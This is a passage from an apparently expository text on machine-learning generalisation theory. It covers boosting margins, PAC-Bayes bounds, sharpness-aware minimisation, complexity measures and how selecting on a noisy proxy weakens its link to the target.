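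Tree depth correctly predicts which algorithm makes more mistakes, but not how many more. On digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees were almost equally deep and their gaps differed by 0.1 points, yet arc-gv made nearly twice as many mistakes. Some of the other differences are small. On breast cancer, for example, the percentages correspond to 21 mistakes for arc-gv and 17 for AdaBoost over ten test sets of 69 cases each.

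The defence also requires a bound that takes depth into account. If H is the set of all trees with 16 leaves, both algorithms have the same complexity term, and arc-gv has the lower value of Breiman's bound even though its error is higher. This is possible because the bounds were far above the errors. Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance*, quote Breiman's remark that the bounds are "greater than one in all practical cases".

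To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms for 100 rounds using trees with only one split. AdaBoost's average margins were now two to four times as large as arc-gv's, although arc-gv still had the larger smallest margin on three of the five data sets. AdaBoost also had the lower test error on four of the five. They take this as support for the view that the whole distribution of margins matters, not the smallest margin alone. But AdaBoost's much larger average margins brought very little extra accuracy. Its advantage in test error was at most 0.7 points, and on breast cancer arc-gv was slightly ahead (4.15% against 4.29%).

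### Raising every margin

Martinez and Gray found a cleaner way to hold complexity fixed. They kept the trees from a trained ensemble and used linear programming to change only their voting weights, so that every margin rose or stayed the same. The smallest margin, the average margin and every percentile therefore also rose or stayed the same, but test performance did not improve.

Tree depth can't explain this result. Martinez and Gray conclude only that other, unknown factors affect the error, not that the margin theory is false. They also describe earlier work in which an algorithm that optimises an average over all the margins beat AdaBoost on most of the data sets tried. Grønlund and colleagues developed a way to remove trees from a vote while nearly preserving its margins. The reduced vote had better margins and a lower test error than an ordinary vote with the same number of trees.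 Larger margins often accompany fewer errors, but raising the margins is not enough to reduce errors.

Meanwhile, the bounds improved. In 2011, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved one that is sharper than Breiman's and depends on an "equilibrium margin", which they calculate from the distribution of margins. AdaBoost usually had a larger equilibrium margin and a lower test error than an algorithm that maximises the smallest margin. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, proved a bound that connects the earlier ones. If p is the share of training examples with a margin below θ, and c stands for ln N · ln|H| / (θ²N), it has the form

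true error ≤ p + O( c + √(p·c) )

If θ is the smallest margin, p is zero and this bound becomes Breiman's. For larger values of p, it is close to the bound of Schapire and colleagues. We can choose the θ that gives the lowest bound, so a few examples with small margins raise it only a little if the rest have large ones. This removes the theoretical reason for maximising the smallest margin.

Bounds of this form can't be made much tighter than Gao and Zhou's. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) constructs data distributions and sets of base predictors for which, with probability at least 1%, some vote has good margins but a true error almost as high as that bound allows. The two results differ only by a factor of √(ln N) in one term.

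A matching lower bound shows only that the upper bound is nearly the best possible for the worst data distribution. On any other distribution, the errors of two votes can fall below their bounds by very different amounts, so the vote with the higher bound can have the lower error.

On real data, a method with better margins can still have a higher test error. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones. On Forest Cover, a data set about types of woodland, AdaBoost had far better margins but a slightly higher test error. LightGBM's trees were also deeper, so both margins and depth favoured AdaBoost. Tree depth, which had explained the arc-gv result, therefore made this one harder to explain.

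The cause was that LightGBM's trees output values close to zero for most inputs, whereas an AdaBoost tree always outputs −1 or 1. Only about one LightGBM output in 5,000 had an absolute value above 0.95. If the first tree correctly classifies an example with an output of 1, and the next 99 equally weighted trees output 0, the margin drops from 1 to 0.01, although no tree has favoured the wrong class.

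Grønlund and colleagues proved a new bound that accounts for the size of the answers. In favourable cases, its complexity term grows with 1/θ instead of 1/θ². On Forest Cover, the new term is slightly smaller for LightGBM than for AdaBoost, and LightGBM also has the lower test error.

The new bound is an advance, but it was designed after the older ones had failed. Tree depth was also brought into the argument after a failure, in 2006. Anyone who used the older margin bounds to choose between the two programs would have picked the less accurate one, with no warning that a term was missing.

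### Minimising the whole bound

Arc-gv improved one term of a bound and let others grow. The obvious remedy is to minimise the whole bound, including the training error. The score is then the bound itself, so steps 1 and 2 hold by construction and only step 3 remains in doubt.

PAC-Bayes bounds suit this approach because they apply to every posterior at once. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used one to get the first non-vacuous bounds of this type for deep networks. In 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. Their upper bounds on the true error were 1.55% for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and 16.7% for CIFAR-10.

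Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, applied the method to samples of only 100 labelled examples. They averaged the weights of several versions of an image model, each already trained for a different task, to make a single model. The labelled examples determine only the proportions of the mixture. Most of their methods learn between one and seven numbers, but the most flexible learns separate proportions for each layer, 196 numbers in all.

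Ordinary training of the flexible version gave vacuous bounds on all five data sets. The table compares the test error from ordinary training with the errors from two alternatives. In one, Kim and colleagues minimised the bound with a prior centred on an equal mixture. In the other, they chose the prior using half of the examples, then minimised the bound on the other half.

| Data set | Ordinary training: test error | Minimised bound: test error | Minimised bound: limit | Prior from data: test error | Prior from data: limit |
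|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 29.2% | 47.1% | 74.4% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 53.5% | 65.3% | 81.9% | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.8% | 57.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% | 59.4% |
| MNIST (digits) | 11.3% | 34.3% | 53.2% | 11.7% | 30.9% |
| DTD (textures) | 56.5% | 58.3% | 66.3% | 56.7% | 75.5% |

Minimising the bound brought it below 100% on every data set but raised the test error on every one. On EuroSAT, the bound fell from 100% to 74.4% while the test error rose by 18 points. The error rose because the model underfit. With only 100 examples and 196 parameters to learn, moving away from the prior raises the bound sharply, so the search stayed close to the prior. The published figures imply that the divergence from the prior fell from about 850 to about 3, and training error rose from 21% to 53%. Minimising the bound produced a model with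 a better guarantee, since nothing useful could be guaranteed about the other model, even though the other model was much more accurate.

Choosing the prior from data recovered most of the lost accuracy, but test error on all five data sets remained slightly higher than with ordinary training.

Minimising the bound did less harm when the method had fewer values to learn. For a method with only seven proportions to learn, it lowered the bound on all five data sets by one to five points. Test error fell on three and rose on two, by at most 1.4 points in either direction. In that range, changes in the bound did not reliably predict changes in the error.

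### Bounds low enough to guarantee an improvement

The same experiments include some guaranteed improvements. On MNIST, the image model had a test error of 51.8% before merging. The flexible merged model with a prior from data has an error bound of 30.9%, so its error must be at least about 20 points lower, assuming that the bound holds and that the large test set estimates the original error accurately. The bound is also below the original model's error on EuroSAT (48.3% against 53.8%) and SVHN (59.4% against 68.4%), but not on traffic signs or textures.

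Kim and colleagues also merged versions of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using 100 examples for each task. They highlight 15 reasoning tasks on which merging worked. On 12 of them, the new bound is below the original model's test error, though sometimes by less than two points, which is within the test's uncertainty.

A model can be guaranteed to improve and still perform poorly. On a task about spotting invalid arguments, the original model was wrong every time, although there are only two possible answers, which suggests that it failed to answer in the required format. The merged model has a test error of 43.3%, and the bound on its error is 67.8%. That bound guarantees that the merged model is better than the original, but not that it is better than random guessing.

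The reinforcement-learning experiments of Zhu and colleagues used far larger samples and are stronger examples, because the compressed language models' guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untuned model's accuracy in every field. But these results do not show that choosing a more compressible model is better than ordinary tuning.

For step 3, then, the size of the drop in a bound matters less than the quality of the predictor used for comparison. A modest bound can prove an improvement over a very bad predictor, but the bound has to be nearly tight if that predictor is already good.

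### How much of the work the prior does

Even a tight bound may not explain why a model does well. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in use, the lowest bound any posterior can achieve depends on the predictors only through the distribution of their training errors under the prior. The network's architecture and the structure of the data affect the lowest bound only through that distribution.

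A bound by the French mathematician Olivier Catoni makes this easy to see. For a number λ > 0 fixed in advance, it has the form

average true error ≤ average training error + λ·KL(Q‖P) + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8Nλ)

The posterior that minimises the right-hand side multiplies the prior weight of each predictor by e^(−training error/λ) and rescales. With this posterior, the first two terms on the right add up to

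−λ · ln( average under the prior of e^(−training error/λ) )

The bound depends on nothing else about the predictors. In the earlier example with two predictors and 500 data points, λ is 0.01, this expression is 0.007, and the other two terms are 0.030 and 0.025. The three terms add up to 0.062, which is the limit of 6.2%.

A low limit therefore requires a prior that already gives enough weight to accurate predictors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate how much for a sample of 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST's training set. To get a limit of 1.5% from Catoni's bound at 96.5% confidence, the prior must put a weight of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. This weight is tiny, but it still means that singling out the good predictors must take no more than about 37 bits of information.

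An uninformed prior puts far less weight on good predictors than Catoni's bound requires. A predictor that guesses every digit at random has a chance below 10^(−50,000) of doing as well as a good predictor. Even a prior that already sorted the images perfectly into 20 groups, two for each digit, and guessed only each group's label would put a weight of about 10⁻²⁰ on good predictors. Tighter bounds would require less, but they also depend on the prior's distribution of errors.

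Researchers usually meet this requirement by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. The remaining data could instead serve as an ordinary test set for the network at the centre of the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two approaches for 14 published results, and the test-set bound was tighter in 13.

| Task | PAC-Bayes limit | Test-set limit | Measured test error |
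|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 70% of the data | 16.67% | 15.60% | 14.90% |
| Electricity prices (the exception) | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

These priors are narrow, so the bound heavily penalises a posterior that moves far from the centre. Almost all the learning happens before anyone minimises the bound, so on this evidence the second part of the method is a complicated way of testing a network that is already good.

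Kim and colleagues found the opposite for small samples. Using 100 to 4,000 examples, they compared a PAC-Bayes method whose prior was learned from half of the data with training on one half and testing on the other. The PAC-Bayes method usually gave the tighter bound on the error. When examples are scarce, training on the second half can still improve the model noticeably, which isn't possible if that half is kept as a test set.

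### Does a low bound explain good performance?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that bounds of this kind reflect good generalisation without explaining it. For example, experimenters had been surprised to find that the posterior sometimes diverges less from the prior in larger networks than in small ones. Picard-Weibel and colleagues think this happens because larger networks trained on the first part of the data make fewer errors on the second part, so the posterior has less to correct. On this interpretation, the bound is low because large networks perform well, so it doesn't explain why they do.

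A prior fixed without any data avoids this circularity. Picard-Weibel and colleagues cite work from 2022 that obtained tight bounds for deep networks using a prior that favours networks that compress well. These bounds show that accurate networks with short descriptions exist for these tasks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit this insight to the idea of compression and see the PAC-Bayes formula as a way to quantify it.

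The claim that models are accurate because a bound was minimised has less support. Among the flexible models in the merging experiments, the one from ordinary training had the lowest error on every data set, even though its bound was vacuous. A better prior might one day yield a low bound for that model too.

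## Do sharpness and other complexity measures still predict generalisation once they are optimised?

Few training methods minimise a whole bound, as the merging experiments did. More often, researchers lower a quantity that appears in some bound, or resembles one, and hope that the true error falls too. The best-studied such quantity is sharpness, which measures how much a network's training loss rises when its weights change slightly. The loss is a smooth penalty for wrong answers that training minimises in place of the error. Methods that penalise sharpness often reduce test error, but sharpness does not reliably indicate which of two networks is more accurate. In at least one experiment, a method that reached lower sharpness produced a much worse network.

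### Why flatness can mean a short description

If small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, the network is flat, and one can write its weights down with fewer digits. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turn this idea into a PAC-Bayes bound. Their posterior is the trained network with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each of its k weights. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, with a width taken from a list fixed in advance. With the best width, the divergence between the two is about

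KL ≈ (k/2) · ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²))

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the noise is small compared with a typical weight, doubling σ lowers the divergence by k·ln 2, or one bit per weight. A network that tolerates twice as much noise therefore has a description that is shorter by about k bits.

Two further steps lead to sharpness. Foret and colleagues replace the average training loss under noise with the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, which the noise rarely exceeds. They also assume that adding noise does not lower the true loss, so that a limit for the noisy network covers the original one. Leaving out smaller terms, the result is

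true loss ≤ (highest training loss within distance ρ) + √( k·ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) / (N − 1) )

Sharpness is the first term on the right minus the training loss at the weights themselves.

### From the bound to sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues do not minimise this bound. They use it to motivate sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), in which each training step has four parts.

1. Take a small batch of training examples and compute the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest.
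2. Move the weights a distance ρ, often 0.05, in that direction.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary training step using the second gradient.

This procedure replaces the theorem's square-root term with weight decay, an ordinary penalty on the squared weights. It takes a single uphill step instead of searching for the highest loss, and uses a small batch instead of the whole training sample. The update also ignores the second-order terms, which account for how the uphill step changes with the weights.

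The square-root term is by far the larger part of the bound. For a network with ten million weights and 50,000 training examples, it exceeds 11 even if ‖w‖ is as small as ρ. The theorem applies to losses of at most 1, so the bound is vacuous, and reducing sharpness cannot make it informative.

Moving the algorithm closer to the theorem did not help much either. When Foret and colleagues restored the second-order terms on one network, its test error was higher. Using five uphill steps instead of one left the test error on CIFAR-10 at 2.77%, and lowered it from 16.72% to 16.60% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. Computing sharpness on larger groups of examples tended to make the network generalise worse. The PAC-Bayes bound describes random changes to the weights, but training with these worked less well than training with uphill changes. These experiments were small, and *Revisiting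 Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes what its title calls a "more faithful and effective implementation". Still, the bound does not explain why the versions that follow it less closely did so well.

SAM has worked well in practice. The table gives the lowest test error Foret and colleagues report for each type of network, with and without SAM. Because each SAM step needs two gradients, they allowed ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data on the two smaller benchmarks.

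| Task | Network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 15.8% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |

The gains were larger with faulty labels. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the training labels on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 48.2% accuracy on clean test images and SAM reached 90.5%. SAM also reduced sharpness. In one network, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. These results show that SAM lowers both sharpness and test error, but not that the lower sharpness causes the lower error.

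### Changing sharpness without changing any answer

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number *a* therefore multiplies its output by *a*. In a two-layer ReLU network, one can multiply all the first layer's weights by *a* and divide all the second layer's weights by *a* without changing the network's output for any input. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this rescaling can make a network arbitrarily sharp.

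The smallest example has one weight in each layer, u and then v, and outputs v·max(0, ux). With a single training example, whose input and target are both 1, the loss is (uv − 1)². Any positive u and v whose product is 1 fit it perfectly. Curvature here means the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight, which is 2(u² + v²).

| Weights | Output for input 1 | Curvature | Highest loss within distance 0.05 | Highest loss if each weight changes by up to 5% |
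|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| u = 10, v = 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

The two networks agree on every input, so they have the same true error, but the second is 50 times as sharp as the first by either of the usual measures. An algorithm that starts from the second network could rebalance its two layers and cut its curvature by 98% without changing any of its outputs.

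In this example, rescaling can't push the curvature below 4. The counterexample therefore proves that sharp networks can generalise well, but leaves open whether all the flattest ones do. Other ways of writing the weights remove this lower limit. Weight normalisation, a common technique, stores a unit's weights as a length and a separate vector that sets only their direction. Making that vector longer flattens the loss around it without limit, without changing the network's output.

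Dinh and colleagues also considered defining flatness as the volume of the connected region of weights with nearly the same loss. Every minimum of a ReLU network is infinitely flat by that definition, because the rescaled copies form an endless region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which also measures the volume of minima, restates their conclusion in its title.

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a good reply to the rescaling objection. It measures sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. The last column of the table shows one version, which gives both networks the same value. Adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of a classifier's outputs, but normalising them corrects for that. Researchers have tested whether the resulting scale-invariant measure predicts accuracy.

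### Comparing measures across thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures. They varied seven settings, including learning rate, depth and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), with three choices for each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second data set brought the total to over 10,000. They trained nearly all of the networks to the same low training loss, so differences in test error came almost entirely from the generalisation gap.

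They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation. The score is the share of network pairs in which the network with the higher complexity also has the larger generalisation gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. The table gives scores for all the networks together and for groups of networks that differ in only one setting.

| Measure | All networks | Only learning rate differs | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs |
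|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Bound from worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Path norm (from products of weights along paths through the network) | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with random noise | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.76 |

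The best sharpness measure ranked about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. The spectral bound, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, ranked about 23% correctly, so reversing its rankings would have been more accurate. The bound from worst-case sharpness is always looser than the PAC-Bayes bound with random noise, but it ranked the networks better, so a tighter bound is not necessarily a better predictor.

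Jiang and colleagues warn that an overall score can mislead. A measure that ranked networks only by depth, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.36, about the same as the path norm.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging a measure's results at all, because a measure can score well on average and fail completely in some situations. They tested 24 measures in many environments, each a pair of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of three layers against four. They trained ten networks with each setting and, for all 100 pairings, checked whether each measure predicted which network had the larger generalisation gap. They made about 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

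Each of the 24 measures ranked every pair wrongly in at least one environment. Some bounds grew as the training sample got larger, while the actual generalisation gap shrank.

This standard is severe, since a measure fails if it does badly in a single environment. Most measures did well when only the sample size changed, and on SVHN alone some were reliable in 90% of environments. Many comparisons were also uninformative. Changing a network's width made so little difference that Dziugaite and colleagues discarded all but 328 of 4,000 width environments as dominated by noise. But anyone who plans to optimise a measure needs to know about its worst cases, and even these tests are milder than optimisation, because every network came from ordinary training and none had been selected for a good score.

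### Adaptive sharpness on larger networks

The evidence for adaptive sharpness came from small image benchmarks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested this measure on transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

- Among 56 image models trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative.
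- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, sharpness did not identify the most accurate on ImageNet. On altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, flatter models consistently made more errors.
- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although on one test their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

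Test error also depends on how well each model fits its training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of complexity. To control for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), flatter ones had clearly lower test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. For transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

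A simple model shows why no version of sharpness can suit every task. Take a linear predictor whose coefficients are products of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Under simplifying assumptions, a suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while the worst-case version equals the largest one. Suppose the coefficient vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) fit the sample equally well. The first has the lower average-case sharpness (1 against 2), and the second has the lower worst-case sharpness (½ against 1). The first is the better choice if only a few inputs matter, and the second is better if all of them matter equally. Which measure to minimise therefore depends on background facts about the task, as with the teacher's two opposed priors.

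### Why correlation does not predict the effect of optimisation

A measure can correlate with accuracy because some third factor affects both. In the experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, sharpness mostly followed the learning rate (the size of the training steps), with higher rates producing flatter networks. Higher rates can also improve accuracy when a network learns from scratch, in which case flatness and accuracy go together. But when training starts from a pretrained model such as CLIP, high rates damage what the model has already learned, so the flatter versions do worse on altered images. Neither correlation shows what would happen if someone lowered sharpness without changing the learning rate.

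Dziugaite and colleagues give a clear example in which the length of a support vector machine's weight vector is informative about generalisation only as long as the training rule determines it. A support vector machine is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an input's features and outputs "yes" or "no" according to its sign. Training picks the shortest weight vector w for which every training example has a sum of at least 1 in the right direction. If some weight vector separates the two classes in this way on the whole population, there is a bound on the true error that is proportional to the length of w. Dividing w by ten after training changes no outputs, because no sum changes sign, but the formula then gives a bound ten times lower. This new bound is not valid, because the proof relies on sums of at least 1.

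A correlation can also hold overall but fail in rare cases that an optimiser finds, like the one exception among a million predictors. For sharpness, these cases include the flattest networks that memorise their training examples.

Optimising a measure is also an imperfect test of it. Jiang and colleagues considered this approach but decided against it because adding the measure to the training objective may make the network harder to train, and because ordinary training may already keep the measure low, so that trying to reduce it further has little effect. A null result would therefore not show whether the measure matters. A result in which the measure and accuracy both fall is more informative.

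### Flattest networks that only memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that small changes to the architecture of two-layer ReLU networks changed whether every network with the lowest possible curvature generalises, and whether sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) finds one that does. They trained the networks on 100 examples, each a list of 30 entries that are either +1 or −1, where the correct output is the product of the first two entries.

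| Architecture | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Yes |
| With biases (a constant added to each unit's input) | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation (each unit rescaled by its typical size over the sample) | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation (all units rescaled together for each input) | No | Yes |

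Among networks with biases, one of the flattest has a separate hidden unit for each training example. Each unit responds only to its own example, so the network outputs zero for every other input. It is right on 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs. Another of the flattest networks uses four hidden units to compute the product correctly for every input. Both have a curvature of 22.3, the minimum for any network of this type that fits the training examples.

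Networks that generalise differently can have the same curvature because, when a network fits its sample exactly, curvature depends only on its behaviour at the training inputs. For the squared loss, it is twice the average, over the training examples, of the squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Whether low curvature at those inputs implies anything about other inputs depends on the architecture. In the plain network, low curvature keeps the weights small enough to give a true error of order d/N, up to logarithmic factors, for inputs with d entries and N training examples.

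In the experiment with biases, SAM reached much lower sharpness than ordinary training with weight decay, but it generalised far worse. Its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data. The search can reach some predictors that are complex despite their low sharpness, and in this experiment SAM reached one.

The result for layer normalisation is harder to explain. Memorising networks are again among the flattest, but SAM found a network that generalises almost perfectly, even when Wen, Li and Ma capped the size of the first layer's weights so that the network could not become flatter merely by enlarging them. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to the better solution, and Wen, Li and Ma do not know what it was. These are toy networks, but they provide direct evidence that SAM can find flat solutions that generalise poorly, and that it can also find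 solutions that generalise well for reasons other than their flatness.

### Limits on any measure of this kind

There are mathematical limits to how good a replacement for sharpness can be. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound computed from the training sample and the trained predictor alone can be tight for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. The paper defines a setting as overparameterised when the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn every candidate rule.

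Their argument supposes that C is a valid upper bound on the generalisation gap, and considers an algorithm that returns the predictor with the lowest C among those that make no training errors. The true rule also makes no training errors, so C for the chosen predictor is at most C for the true rule. If C were always tight, it would be close to zero for the true rule, whose gap is zero. The chosen predictor would then have a true error close to zero, whatever the true rule was, and the algorithm could learn every candidate rule from the sample. By assumption, no algorithm can do this, so C must be large for some true rules even though they make no errors.

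The quantitative version uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate predictors can label in every possible way. If the sample size is at most half the VC dimension, any estimate of the true error computed from the sample and the predictor is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of algorithm-distribution pairs, so the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases.

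Knowing the training algorithm helps only in part. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns enough of certain parity functions well, no formula can estimate its true error to within 1/4 on every distribution. A parity function's output depends on whether an even or odd number of selected input bits are 1, and some neural networks provably learn such functions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) had already proved that bounds that hold for a whole set of predictors at once can't explain why some networks trained by gradient descent have a small true error.

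Gastpar and colleagues count sharpness and PAC-Bayes flatness measures among the bounds their first theorem covers, though they acknowledge that others classify these measures differently. Their theorems limit how tight a bound can be across all distributions, including many that resemble no real task. Valid bounds remain valid and can still be tight on particular tasks, as the bounds of Zhu and colleagues were for compressed language models. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend developing bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and data distribution, and stating the assumptions about both openly.

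## Why does stronger selection on a proxy weaken its link to the target?

Sharpness tracked accuracy in some groups of networks but did so very poorly among the flattest ones. Simple probability models show how this can happen to any score. They treat the score as the target plus an error, so selecting for high scores favours large errors as well as good values of the target. The outcome depends mainly on how often very large errors occur. These models describe step 1 when low complexity is the target.

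### Selection with normal errors

Write M = G + ξ, where M is the score, G the target and ξ the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances a and b. To find how much of a high score is real, choose a number k for which G − kM has zero covariance with M. The covariance of G with M is a, and the variance of M is a + b, so k must be a/(a + b). Because these variables are jointly normal, zero covariance makes G − kM independent of M. It therefore averages zero at every score, which gives

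average target at score m = m · a / (a + b)

If the target and the error both have variance 1, then on average half of a high score comes from the target and half from error. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, and the standard deviation of the score is √2, so the best score among 1,000 candidates averages about 4.6. Selecting that candidate raises the target by about 2.3 on average, half the gain in the score. Selecting on the target itself would raise it by 3.24.

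*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this excess the winner's curse of model selection. The excess grows with the number of candidates, from 1.1 for the best of 10 to 3.4 for the best of a million.

Suppose that 1,000 predictors have description lengths averaging 300 bits, with a standard deviation of 40, and that a score estimates each length with an independent error whose standard deviation is also 40. The predictor with the shortest estimated length has an estimate of about 117 bits and a true length of about 208. With 500 labels, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.46 for a 300-bit predictor and 0.38 for the selected one, but using the estimated length gives 0.29. Selection has tightened the bound, but by less than the score implies.

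Stronger selection weakens the link because the remaining scores lie close together, just above the cut-off, while the part of the target that the score does not predict varies as much as before. When the variances are equal, the correlation between score and target is 0.71 across all candidates but about 0.25 among the top one in 1,000.

Experiments support the formula. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. They picked the best version on a small set of questions and tested it on others. With 16 questions for selection, only 1–51% of the winner's lead over the average version remained on the other questions. Across nine set-ups and several sample sizes, the normal model predicted this share with an average error of 0.06.

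Even normally distributed errors can do harm when a search repeatedly decides whether to replace its current candidate. Suppose every change the search tries adds 10 bits to a description, and the score estimates each change's effect with an independent error whose standard deviation is 10 bits. About 16% of the changes will look like savings, of about 5 bits on average. If the search accepts all of these, then after 100 attempts it will have added about 160 bits, while the estimated savings will total about 80. Hu and Tang prove that a search drifts toward worse results whenever all the proposed changes are equally harmful and it accepts any apparent gain.

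### Errors with heavier tails

Some error distributions produce large errors much more often than the normal distribution does. Suppose candidates save between 0 and 200 bits relative to a starting predictor, with all savings equally likely. A score overstates each saving by an independent amount that averages 15–17 bits and has a standard deviation of 15. The table gives the average real saving, in bits, among candidates that reach a given score. The last column uses a distribution in which the chance that the error exceeds x bits is (10/x)^2.5, for x of at least 10.

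| Score is at least | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 bits | 166 | 166 | 166 |
| 210 bits | 189 | 185 | 186 |
| 300 bits | 198 | 185 | 143 |
| 1,000 bits | 200 | 185 | 109 |

With normal errors, each further bit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a very high score is most likely to come from a candidate with the largest possible real saving. With exponential errors, each further bit reduces the probability by the same factor, so once the threshold passes 200 bits, raising it does not change the distribution of real savings among the remaining candidates.

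With power-law errors, each additional bit makes an error rarer by a smaller proportion. A score of 1,000 requires an error of at least 800 bits, and an error of 980 bits is not much rarer than one of 820. Candidates with small real savings therefore reach that score almost as often as those with large ones, and the average real saving among candidates with that score falls back towards 100 bits, its value without selection.

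El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove the general results behind these columns. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless, as with exponential errors, and strong when it is harmful, as with power-law errors. For normal errors they find only a very weak effect, because the correlation between proxy and target among the top scores falls extremely slowly.

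In all three columns, the score has a correlation of about 0.97 with the real saving across all candidates. Even so, with power-law errors, the average real saving peaks at about the top 6% of scores. An ordinary search can go past that peak, because with these errors about one candidate in 1,200 scores 300 or more, and one in 75,000 scores 1,000 or more. With normal errors, only one in 11 billion would reach 300.

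Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give general conditions for independent errors. In the limit, selection gains nothing if two things are true:

- The error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two such errors have a huge sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.
- The chance that the target exceeds t, multiplied by some power of t greater than 1, becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds t.

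Selection keeps working if, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t. Normally distributed errors meet this condition.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a favourable case in which the target has a heavier tail than the error, so the highest scores come mostly from the target. This can't help when the target is low complexity, because no description is shorter than zero bits, which limits how many bits can be saved from any starting predictor. Whether strong selection on a complexity score works therefore depends on the error.

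### When errors depend on the target

A complexity score's errors probably depend on the predictor's complexity. If the score never implies a negative length, it can understate the length of a 20-bit predictor by at most 20 bits, but that of a 500-bit predictor by as much as 500. The largest underestimates, which are the dangerous errors, are therefore possible only for complex predictors.
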